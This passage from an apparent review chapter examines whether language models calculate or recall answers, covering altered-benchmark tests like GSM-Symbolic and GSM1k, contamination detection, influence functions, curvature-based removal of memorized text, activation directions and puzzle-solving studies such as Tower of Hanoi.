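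### Late-2026 models, written steps and code

The leading models of late 2026 add 100-digit numbers reliably when they can reason in writing first. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) had each model solve 20 sums at every length tested, without using code. The three strongest models got every sum of 10, 30 and 100 digits right.

| Correct sums out of 20 | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
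| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 |

Most of Gemini's failures came from running out of space to write. The other two models gave complete answers with 1 to 637 wrong digits, and these had the same form as correct ones. Getting all 20 answers right is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent, so this test cannot show that 100-digit sums are free of errors.

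Models that answer directly still fail on much smaller problems, at least in multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right without written reasoning, but that even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones this way.

Running code makes the calculation itself exact. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could use code, and its remaining errors came from not using code or from miscopying the result. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that errors remain possible with tools in general, because the model still has to translate the question into the right program.

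Mohsenvand also proved that if each step can depend on earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length, because some possible model would pass every test and fail on a longer problem. Sketchpad avoids this by showing a small model only one column at a time, with two digits and a carry. An ordinary program moves between columns and records the results. Addition has 242 such views, counting blanks. If the model is right on all of them and the program is correct, sums of any length will be right. The trained model passed this check. The neural network acts as a lookup table, and the program uses it to carry out the addition algorithm.

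## Benchmark problems with changed numbers, rules or wording

A tester can make up a new 50-digit sum at any time, so no model can have stored the answer. But most benchmarks are fixed sets of published problems whose solutions circulate on the web, so a high score may come from contamination. Researchers check for this with paired tests, which compare a model's answers to the original problems with its answers to altered versions.

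Some edits to a benchmark problem leave the solution method intact, and a model that has learned the method should do as well on the new version as on the old. Other edits change the correct answer, so the model's output should change too. A model that relies on stored answers can fail both tests, by failing the edited version of a problem it could solve before or by repeating an answer that is no longer correct.

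### One word problem in four versions

The table adapts a problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) in which language models have to work out how many kiwis Oliver has. He picks some on Friday, some on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday.

| Version | Friday, Saturday | Change | Correct answer | Revealing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44, 58 | None | 190 | |
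| New numbers | 31, 47 | Different amounts | 140 | 190, the old answer |
| Irrelevant sentence | 44, 58 | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 185, from subtracting five |
| Changed rule | 44, 58 | All numbers are in base nine | 212 | 190, from adding in base ten |

Base nine uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. Sunday's amount is still 88. The last digits, 4, 8 and 8, add up to twenty, which is two nines and 2, so the last digit of the total is 2 and the carry is 2. With the carry, the next column adds up to nineteen, which is two nines and 1, so the total is 212.

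A model that only looks up whole problems would fail when the numbers change, but one that retrieves exemplars could still succeed by finding a similar solved problem and copying its steps with the new amounts. Adding an irrelevant sentence can expose a heuristic such as "use every number in the text". Results from changing a rule are the hardest to interpret. A model with a flawless algorithm for base ten would still fail in another base if it could not adjust the carry, much as the network for addition modulo 113 cannot switch to another modulus. Such a failure shows that the model's procedure is narrow, but not that the model looked up its answers.

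### Freshly written school problems

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. To test how much models relied on having seen these problems, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new ones in the same style, without help from a language model. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* calls the new set GSM1k.

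The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as those in GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. Two models trained only on text from before GSM8K appeared also did about equally well on both sets.

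Accuracy on the new problems in GSM1k was up to 8 per cent lower. The Phi and Mistral models showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Even the models with a gap could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 per cent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, which a lookup table of old problems could not do.

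Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the problems, but the relationship was loose. The training data of the Llemma models contained a few of the test problems, yet these models had almost no gap. Another model had one of the largest gaps although it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information can also leak indirectly, for example when developers train on similar problems or keep whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

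A model may show no gap even if its training data included test problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to remove test problems from the data of its largest model alone. More likely, this model could solve such problems whether or not it had seen them.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 problems, then tested 25 models on them. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the scores on the new versions, which could be a sign of contamination. GPT-4o and Llama3-8B scored only negligibly lower on the new versions than on the originals.

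Scores also varied between sets, with the best and worst more than 12 percentage points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 apart for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this suspicious because every set requires the same reasoning steps, but chance would produce a spread of this size. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points above the worst. The spread does show that the models solved some versions of a problem and failed others, but a model that executes a procedure unreliably would do the same.

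The average drop has also been criticized. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences between questions. It found that the drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the new problems, although it also identified some specific kinds of failure. The average also depends on which models are tested, and ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that all but one of the open models in the original study were small.

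The GSM-NoOp variant adds a sentence to each problem that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65 per cent for Phi-3-mini. One problem asks for a total number of kiwis and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. Adding eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra sentence, to the prompt mostly did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, in which a remark of this kind usually calls for an operation.

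Another explanation is that the models treated the sentence as relevant because people rarely mention a number for no reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this in March 2026. Because the original GSM-NoOp problems were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra sentence for each of 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. Adding these sentences lowered accuracy about as much as in the 2024 study. GPT-5.5 then judged that a reasonable solver might take all but 117 of the sentences into account. One that a solver might take into account stated that three of a player's baskets were later found to be worth two points instead of three. One of the 117 stated that four of the boys in a group had sisters among the girls.

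On the 117 remaining problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one available when the original study came out, so the change for that model must come from the selection of sentences rather than from better training. However, a language model did the selecting and may have rejected the sentences that mislead language models, so there is some risk of circularity. A second audit by Claude Opus passed about 36 per cent of the sentences, and these also caused no clear drop, but people would be better judges. The kiwi problem is also less ambiguous than the one about baskets, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

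Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call whose per-minute rate drops after 10 minutes. A longer version adds a second rate cut after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell by more with each addition, which they took as further evidence of pattern matching. But as with long sums, an accelerating decline is compatible with either a procedure or a set of heuristics.

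### Edits that make the old answer wrong

A model that repeats the old answer to a changed question gives more direct evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, looked for such answers using 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They tested three reasoning models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, all trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

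They selected problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning, because recall is most plausible for these. They then made two versions of each problem. One changed a single number so that the old answer became wrong, and the other reworded the text but kept the answer. The results for the largest model were as follows.

| Per cent of problems | English | Japanese | Swahili |
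|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed, old answer repeated, no written reasoning | 32 | 47 | 37 |
| Number changed, old answer repeated, with written reasoning | 20 | 26 | 22 |
| Reworded, correct answer, no written reasoning | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Reworded, correct answer, with written reasoning | 99 | 98 | 92 |

The model thus seems to have recalled some answers, but less often when it wrote out its reasoning. The figures for repeated answers are upper bounds on recall, because about 10 per cent of the edits mistakenly left the correct answer unchanged, and a model given ten attempts has more chances to reach the old answer by accident.

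Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recompute their answers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they recall some of them, because the study checked only whether the model repeated the old answer, not whether it found the new one. A model that failed to recall an answer and guessed would look the same as one that calculated. The rewording results support the conclusion, since recognition of the exact text can't easily explain 81 per cent accuracy without written reasoning. But a model could also answer reworded problems by exemplar retrieval if it represents the two versions similarly.

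### Searching for contamination without the training data

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data have to infer contamination from its behaviour. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, did this for eight models that write and analyse computer code. They made small changes to each prompt, of a kind that a person would ignore, and increased them step by step. If m(j) is the quality of the output after step j, then

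sensitivity = the largest drop from m(j) to m(j + 1)

The idea is that performance on memorized text collapses once the text no longer matches, whereas performance based on general patterns declines gradually. StarCoder reached values of up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems that its developers had included in its training data. All eight models had low values on two benchmarks that many researchers suspected of contamination. The values were below 0.1 on CVEFixes and 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other program repair tests.

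Djiré and colleagues suggest that models generalize on these two benchmarks. They acknowledge that high sensitivity can also occur when a model knows too little about a task to cope with any variation. Low sensitivity is ambiguous too, because a model that scores badly from the start can't drop much further.

Memorization predicts opposite results in these tests and in those of Liu and colleagues. A model that relies on memory should do worse after a harmless change but give the same output after a change to a crucial number. Readers therefore need to know whether an edit changed the correct answer before they can interpret a drop in accuracy or an unchanged output.

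Another approach is to hide part of a test question and ask the model to fill it in. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) did this with six models and 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. They told the models the correct option and asked for the text of a missing wrong one. On average the models reproduced it word for word 14 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-235B did so 21 per cent of the time. Someone who had never seen the question could rarely do this unless the options followed an obvious pattern.

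The headline figure, that 72.5 per cent of questions show signs of memorization, is much less convincing. It also counts questions for which a model restored a single missing word, which often takes only a good knowledge of English. In a further test, average accuracy on about 100 questions fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent when they were reworded to refer to key things indirectly. But GPT-4o had written the new versions, and its accuracy did not fall. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 per cent on the original questions, which is so low for that model that something probably went wrong in the testing.

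### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A tester can change the rules that apply to a problem instead of editing the problem itself. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with tasks such as addition in base nine. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the paper used 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. Each task had a familiar version and a counterfactual one, in which some normal assumption no longer held.

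A model could fail the counterfactual version simply because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added a simpler question to check that it understood. For base nine, the question might ask which number follows 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the counterfactual tasks, with or without written steps. In most cases, however, the models did better than chance on these tasks, so they had some ability that was not tied to the familiar rule.

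People are also likely to be slower and less accurate in base nine, even if they understand it perfectly. Habits from years of practice in base ten, such as carrying at ten, interfere. A solver can therefore know a general method and still show a gap between the two versions. It matters more whether the gap closes when the solver has time to work carefully. These results describe models from 2023, before the first reasoning models.

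*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) kept the rules of addition but changed the symbols. Each prompt defined new symbols for the digits, the plus sign and the equals sign, then used them to write a sum. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for plus, so the sum 34,825 + 6,071 read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40,896, in digits or in the new symbols, not "Paris".

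The same five sums appeared at every level of difficulty, and each model tried each of them ten times.

| Correct sums, per cent | Meaningless letters | Unrelated words | A statement | A request for a longer text | A question with a one-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| DeepSeek r1 | 96 | 90 | 82 | 60 | 40 |

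An algorithm should give the right result whatever the symbols mean, but GPT-4o got fewer sums right as the symbols formed more meaningful sentences. It still recognized the task as a calculation every time. De Leeuw and colleagues recorded only whether the final result was correct, so the errors could come from translating the symbols or from adding the numbers.

They conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning ability and that written reasoning may even make matters worse. The results for o1, a reasoning model, do not fit this conclusion well. It got every sum right at four of the five levels, and at the last level it answered the question instead of the sum in three of 50 attempts. The evidence against written reasoning comes mainly from r1, whose scores are identical to GPT-4o's at four levels. Such a match would be very unlikely, and one of the two rows may contain an error.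 The hardest prompts also include what looks like an instruction to answer in one word, so they partly test how a model resolves conflicting instructions. The only result for a newer model is a single attempt by o3, which attempted the sum but answered 9,496.

### Visual puzzles and unintended rules

The tests so far compare answers, but a study at the Santa Fe Institute also asked models to state the rule they had used. The study used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, such as removing the top and bottom objects, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91 per cent of the puzzles right and GPT-4 got 25 per cent.

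Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three later models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They presented the grids as images or as text that used a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. They then sorted the rules the models stated into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples at all. The models could run Python code in the tests shown here.

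| Per cent | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: correct grids | 75.6 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | about 27 | about 27 | about 19 |
| Images: correct grids | 29.2 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Images: intended rule stated | 40.0 | 23.5 | 14.4 |

People, who saw images, got 73 per cent of the grids right on the first attempt, and about 7 per cent of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. (The earlier figure of 91 per cent probably allowed more attempts.) On text, o3 matched people's accuracy but relied on unintended or wrong rules more often. On images, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the right rule, because they often stated it but then failed to produce the grid.

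In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. This gave the correct output only because of how the colours were numbered. A paired test that renumbered them would break the rule without changing the puzzle for a person.

Such a rule is an exact procedure for a different function that happens to agree with the intended one on the examples, as quus agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57. It is neither a stored answer nor a vague resemblance, and its only flaw is that it would fail on other puzzles about the same idea.

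How much this explains depends on whether the rule a model states is the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the output matched the stated rule in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined, so the stated rule is a reasonable guide, but it does not reveal the process inside the model. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, the stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. The comparison with people also has gaps. About 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colours.

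*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents a larger set of puzzles that makes it harder for an unintended rule to succeed by luck. Its 1,600 puzzles are newly generated, which also avoids contamination from the public ones. Each has three examples and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5 per cent of the grids right, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4 per cent. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

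If a model applied the right rule perfectly on some puzzles and failed on every grid in the rest, it would get all ten grids right on about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If its correct answers were spread at random over all the grids, it would do so on only about 1 per cent. The actual result lies between these figures. The best models probably apply a fully reliable rule to some puzzles. On others, they probably use a rule that works for only some of the grids or make mistakes in applying the right one.

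Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, so the scores do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine also accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. However, researchers can examine the internal activity of open models. In these models, puzzles with quite different rules and scenes produced similar activity when they required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. This suggests that the models represent the operations in a general form, but, as with a probe, the similarity does not show that they use this information to find the answer.

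## Tracing answers to training data and removing memorized text from the weights

Changing a benchmark question tests only indirectly whether a model has stored the answer. Researchers with access to the training data can instead estimate which documents made an answer more likely. With access to the weights, they can try to remove what the model has memorized and see which abilities remain.

### Which documents influenced an answer

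The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the training data, train the model again and check how much less likely the answer has become. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

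influence of a document = −g · H⁻¹ · d

Here g is the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with each weight, and d is the same rate for the model's loss on the document. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. A document has a high influence if adjusting the weights to fit it better would also make the answer more likely. A score of 1 means the document raised the answer's log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

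The researchers studied two versions of Cohere's language model Command R, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and worked through 40 mathematical questions in written steps. The smaller model solved two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million documents, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the training data.

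The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. They contained the answers to only two of the smaller model's mathematical questions and none of the larger model's. The slope questions shared many influential documents even though their numbers differed, while most factual questions each had their own. Questions that looked similar to the slope questions but required no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. A formula or code for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for all 20 slope questions in the larger model and for 16 in the smaller model.

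Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving answers. The results are evidence against a lookup table of whole problems. They are weaker evidence against exemplar retrieval, because many influential documents contained worked solutions to similar arithmetic problems with different numbers, as one would expect if the model answered by analogy. Influence scores identify which texts shaped the relevant weights, but not what calculation those weights perform.

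The missing answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a document can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for answers outside the top 500 documents, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one. They acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents the sample missed, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

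In the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. If the model retrieved facts from a few documents, that share should have been larger for factual answers. The result may be noise, or a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it. The estimates also leave out the attention layers and the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

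### Curvature and memorized text

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Goodfire, presents a method for removing memorized text that also relies on curvature. If a model has memorized a passage word for word, a small change to the right combination of weights will disrupt its recitation and sharply raise the loss on that passage. Such a combination is called a direction, and the loss on the passage has high curvature along it.

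But different memorized passages depend on different directions, so a direction with high curvature for one passage can have a low average over many texts. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the others, its average is 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages and preserve what many texts share.

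Merullo and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens and split weight matrices in three of the later perceptron layers into components. They kept enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60 per cent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9 per cent of a set of memorized training passages exactly for 48 tokens, compared with 3.4 per cent afterwards. For famous historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. An earlier method, which needs a list of passages to forget, worked about as well on the training passages, but the model could still reproduce 60 per cent of the quotations.

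The edit did not erase the text completely. When the researchers varied where a memorized passage began in the prompt, the average length of an exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Curvature also has limits as a measure of memorization in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a related measure marks the transition to memorizing but does not reflect how often the model copies a particular image.

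### Why the edited model got sums wrong

The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept, per cent |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

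One explanation is that a model of this size has memorized many sums, which the edit removed along with the quotations. Another is that the model does calculate, but with precise mechanisms that it uses for few other texts. Merullo and colleagues don't rule out either, and their method cannot distinguish between them because it ranks directions by their average importance over a sample of text. Even a circuit that added perfectly would have a low average curvature if few of those texts contained sums.

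The results for facts suggest that the edit harms rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on the rarest kind, the chief executives of companies. The heuristic neurons and circular representations found in similar models make it less likely that the drop in arithmetic accuracy came only from losing memorized sums, although nobody has checked whether the edit damaged those components.

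The results in the table may also reflect whether the information a model needs is in the prompt or in its weights. A logic puzzle or a question with a source text supplies most of the information in the prompt. Without a source text, the model has to get the fact from its weights, and a sum likewise requires number facts or a way of calculating that the prompt does not supply. Among the tasks that people call reasoning, accuracy rose from 76 to 81 per cent at evaluating true-or-false expressions but fell from 62 to 40 per cent at counting objects.

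### A direction between recall and reasoning

Other researchers have looked for the difference between memory and reasoning in a model's activity. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. At the last token of each question, they calculated

direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on memory questions

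Adding a multiple of this direction to the activity makes the input to the later layers more like that of a typical reasoning question, and subtracting it does the reverse. Adding it raised Llama3-8B's score on the reasoning part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent, and subtracting it raised the score on the memory part from 41.1 to 48.3 per cent. Gemma2-9B gained more, 15.5 points on the reasoning part and 12.6 on the memory part, but most gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. Mistral-7B improved by about one point on two sets of reasoning questions and not at all on a third.

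Whether the direction distinguishes two mechanisms depends on how the researchers sorted the questions. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each MMLU-Pro question required, and assigned each of the other benchmarks entirely to one group. They counted GSM8K as reasoning, for example, and a set of questions about popular facts as memory. One question in the memory group asks how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v. Llama first answered v/4, then gave the correct answer, v, after the researchers pushed its activity towards memory. But one can also reach v by reasoning that the speed depends on the air, not the frequency.

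In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested how much of the separation could come from the choice of questions, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction in the model's activity sorted 99.75 per cent of them correctly, while a program that looked only at the words in the questions sorted 96 per cent. The model's activity therefore contains a little more information than the vocabulary, but the direction could largely reflect the difference between mathematics and factual questions.

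Nabi mainly asked whether the direction survives further training, because one training method uses a fixed direction from the original model as a guide. In a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, a new direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the old one was only 0.453 (an angle of about 63 degrees). Nabi compared two existing models and did not intervene in either, so the result does not show what the direction does or exactly which part of the training moved it.

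*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem, although it switched off components instead of adding a direction. It identified separate sets of components for recall and reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B. Disabling the recall components reduced factual accuracy by 15 per cent, and disabling the reasoning components reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks by 14 per cent. In both cases, the other ability was hardly affected.

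This apparently clean split is based on 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 per cent amounts to four or five answers. Some reasoning tasks were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which require working out grammatical rules from examples. Another reasoning task asked which continent Paris is in, given that it is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. A model could take that answer from the prompt or recall it. Fartale and colleagues conclude that later layers handle reasoning, but two of the three layers they list as consistently specialized for it are among the first in the network.

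Studies also classify the same problems differently. Hong and colleagues and Nabi treat GSM8K problems as reasoning questions, while the Goodfire experiment puts them in its mathematics group, where performance fell more than it did on factual recall. These results are easier to explain if GSM8K requires several abilities, such as understanding a story and adding numbers, and each method is sensitive to a different one. They would be hard to reconcile if recall and reasoning were two mechanisms and each benchmark depended on them in a fixed way.

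"Reasoning" can also be divided into individual operations. Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, found separate directions for such operations in the language model Phi-4. When the model had to plan a short route through several places, adding one direction made it choose the nearest next place more often, and adding another made it propose more routes.

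### The same question with a true and a false answer

Researchers can avoid comparing different tasks by giving one question two possible answers, one that a model can calculate and one that it can only have memorized. Hong and colleagues came close to this by comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which contains new versions of its problems. Suppressing their direction hurt performance more on the new versions than on the originals, and they infer that the models had partly memorized GSM8K. A difference in subject cannot explain the result, because both sets contain the same kinds of problem.

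In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch, which gave them full control over both answers. One task was adding two four-digit numbers. In 5 per cent of the 40,000 training sums, every digit of the answer was wrong, so a network could reproduce those answers only by memorizing them.

After 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct answer to almost all the sums with false answers, even though it had never seen those correct answers. From about step 5,000 it began to learn the false answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers correctly. Grokking happens in the opposite order, with memorization first.

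The finished network still calculated the correct answer before giving the false one, which a lookup table would not need to do. Du and colleagues turned the activity after each layer into a prediction of the first digit. After the next-to-last layer, this prediction was correct for about half the sums with false answers and matched the false answer for about a tenth. After the last layer, it matched the false answer almost every time.

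The activity of single neurons suggests how the network makes the change. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It should have been active for 3,536 + 4,028, which equals 7,564, but the training data gave the answer as 6,108. After the network memorized that false answer, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18, though its general pattern of response changed little. When the researchers replaced the activity of the perceptron layers with that of the earlier version, the network stopped giving most of the false answers but remained almost as good at new sums.

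A second task required combining two facts. To answer who Adam's mentor has a crush on, the network has to find that the mentor is Drew and then find who Drew has a crush on. Removing the information about Drew from the network's activity made correct answers less likely. It also made memorized false answers less likely, by a smaller amount, even though a network that has memorized an answer to the whole question does not need to identify Drew.

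In these networks, memorization reused much of the machinery for calculating. The Goodfire edit had a related effect on an image classifier that had memorized false labels for a tenth of its training images. After the edit, the classifier gave the correct label for 66.5 per cent of those images, up from 10.5 per cent. Neither result shows that large language models store ordinary facts in this way. Du and colleagues used tiny networks with few false answers, and a false sum, unlike the name of a company's chief executive, conflicts with a rule.

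Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, compared how planted memories and written reasoning affect the answers of larger models. They trained each reasoning model to give a particular wrong option on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. Separately, they added a misleading hint to its written reasoning, such as that a reliable expert suggests option B. Each method could change the answer in every model tested.

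When the hint and the planted memory pointed to different wrong options, an 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 followed the hint 37.8 per cent of the time and the memory 38.1 per cent. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions, the figures fell to 25.9 and 26.2 per cent. Larger models were also harder to mislead, and both hints and planted memories worked less often on mathematics and logic than on other subjects. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning were more likely to argue for the planted answer than those trained by reinforcement learning.

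The researchers also used activation patching on the 5 per cent of attention heads whose activity best predicted whether the model would give a planted answer. Replacing these heads' activity with activity from the original model restored the original answer in 87.2 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for randomly chosen heads. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads control the competition between reasoning and retrieval, but heads that only transmit the chosen answer would produce the same result.

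The hint is also a poor stand-in for reasoning, because a model that follows it is accepting an expert's opinion rather than carrying out a faulty step in a calculation. Wang and colleagues interpret resistance to the hint as confidence in the original reasoning, but a model that had firmly memorized the right answer would resist it too. Changing a number in the middle of the written calculation would be a more direct test, because the final answer should change predictably if the model is using that number.

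## Puzzles and new proofs: reasoning written out step by step

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and the text often looks like a procedure carried out one step at a time. Ordinary mathematics problems make it hard to tell whether the model is really following a procedure, because each problem has many possible solutions and some may be in the training data. Puzzles with exact rules are easier to study because a program can check every move and a tester can make the puzzle larger without changing its rules.

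In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on four such puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard method moves the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

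M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is an algorithm in the strict sense, since the same instructions work for any number of disks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The models started to fail at around seven or eight disks, and almost no attempt succeeded beyond a certain size, which differed between models. The chain of thought grew longer up to about that size and then became shorter, although the models had plenty of room to write more.

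Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same point as without it. The same happened in Checker Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. So the models were not failing mainly because they didn't know the method.

The models did much worse on River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed a version with three pairs that takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit exemplar retrieval. But the puzzles also differ in how they are solved, since a simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing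 requires comparing possible crossings and looking ahead.

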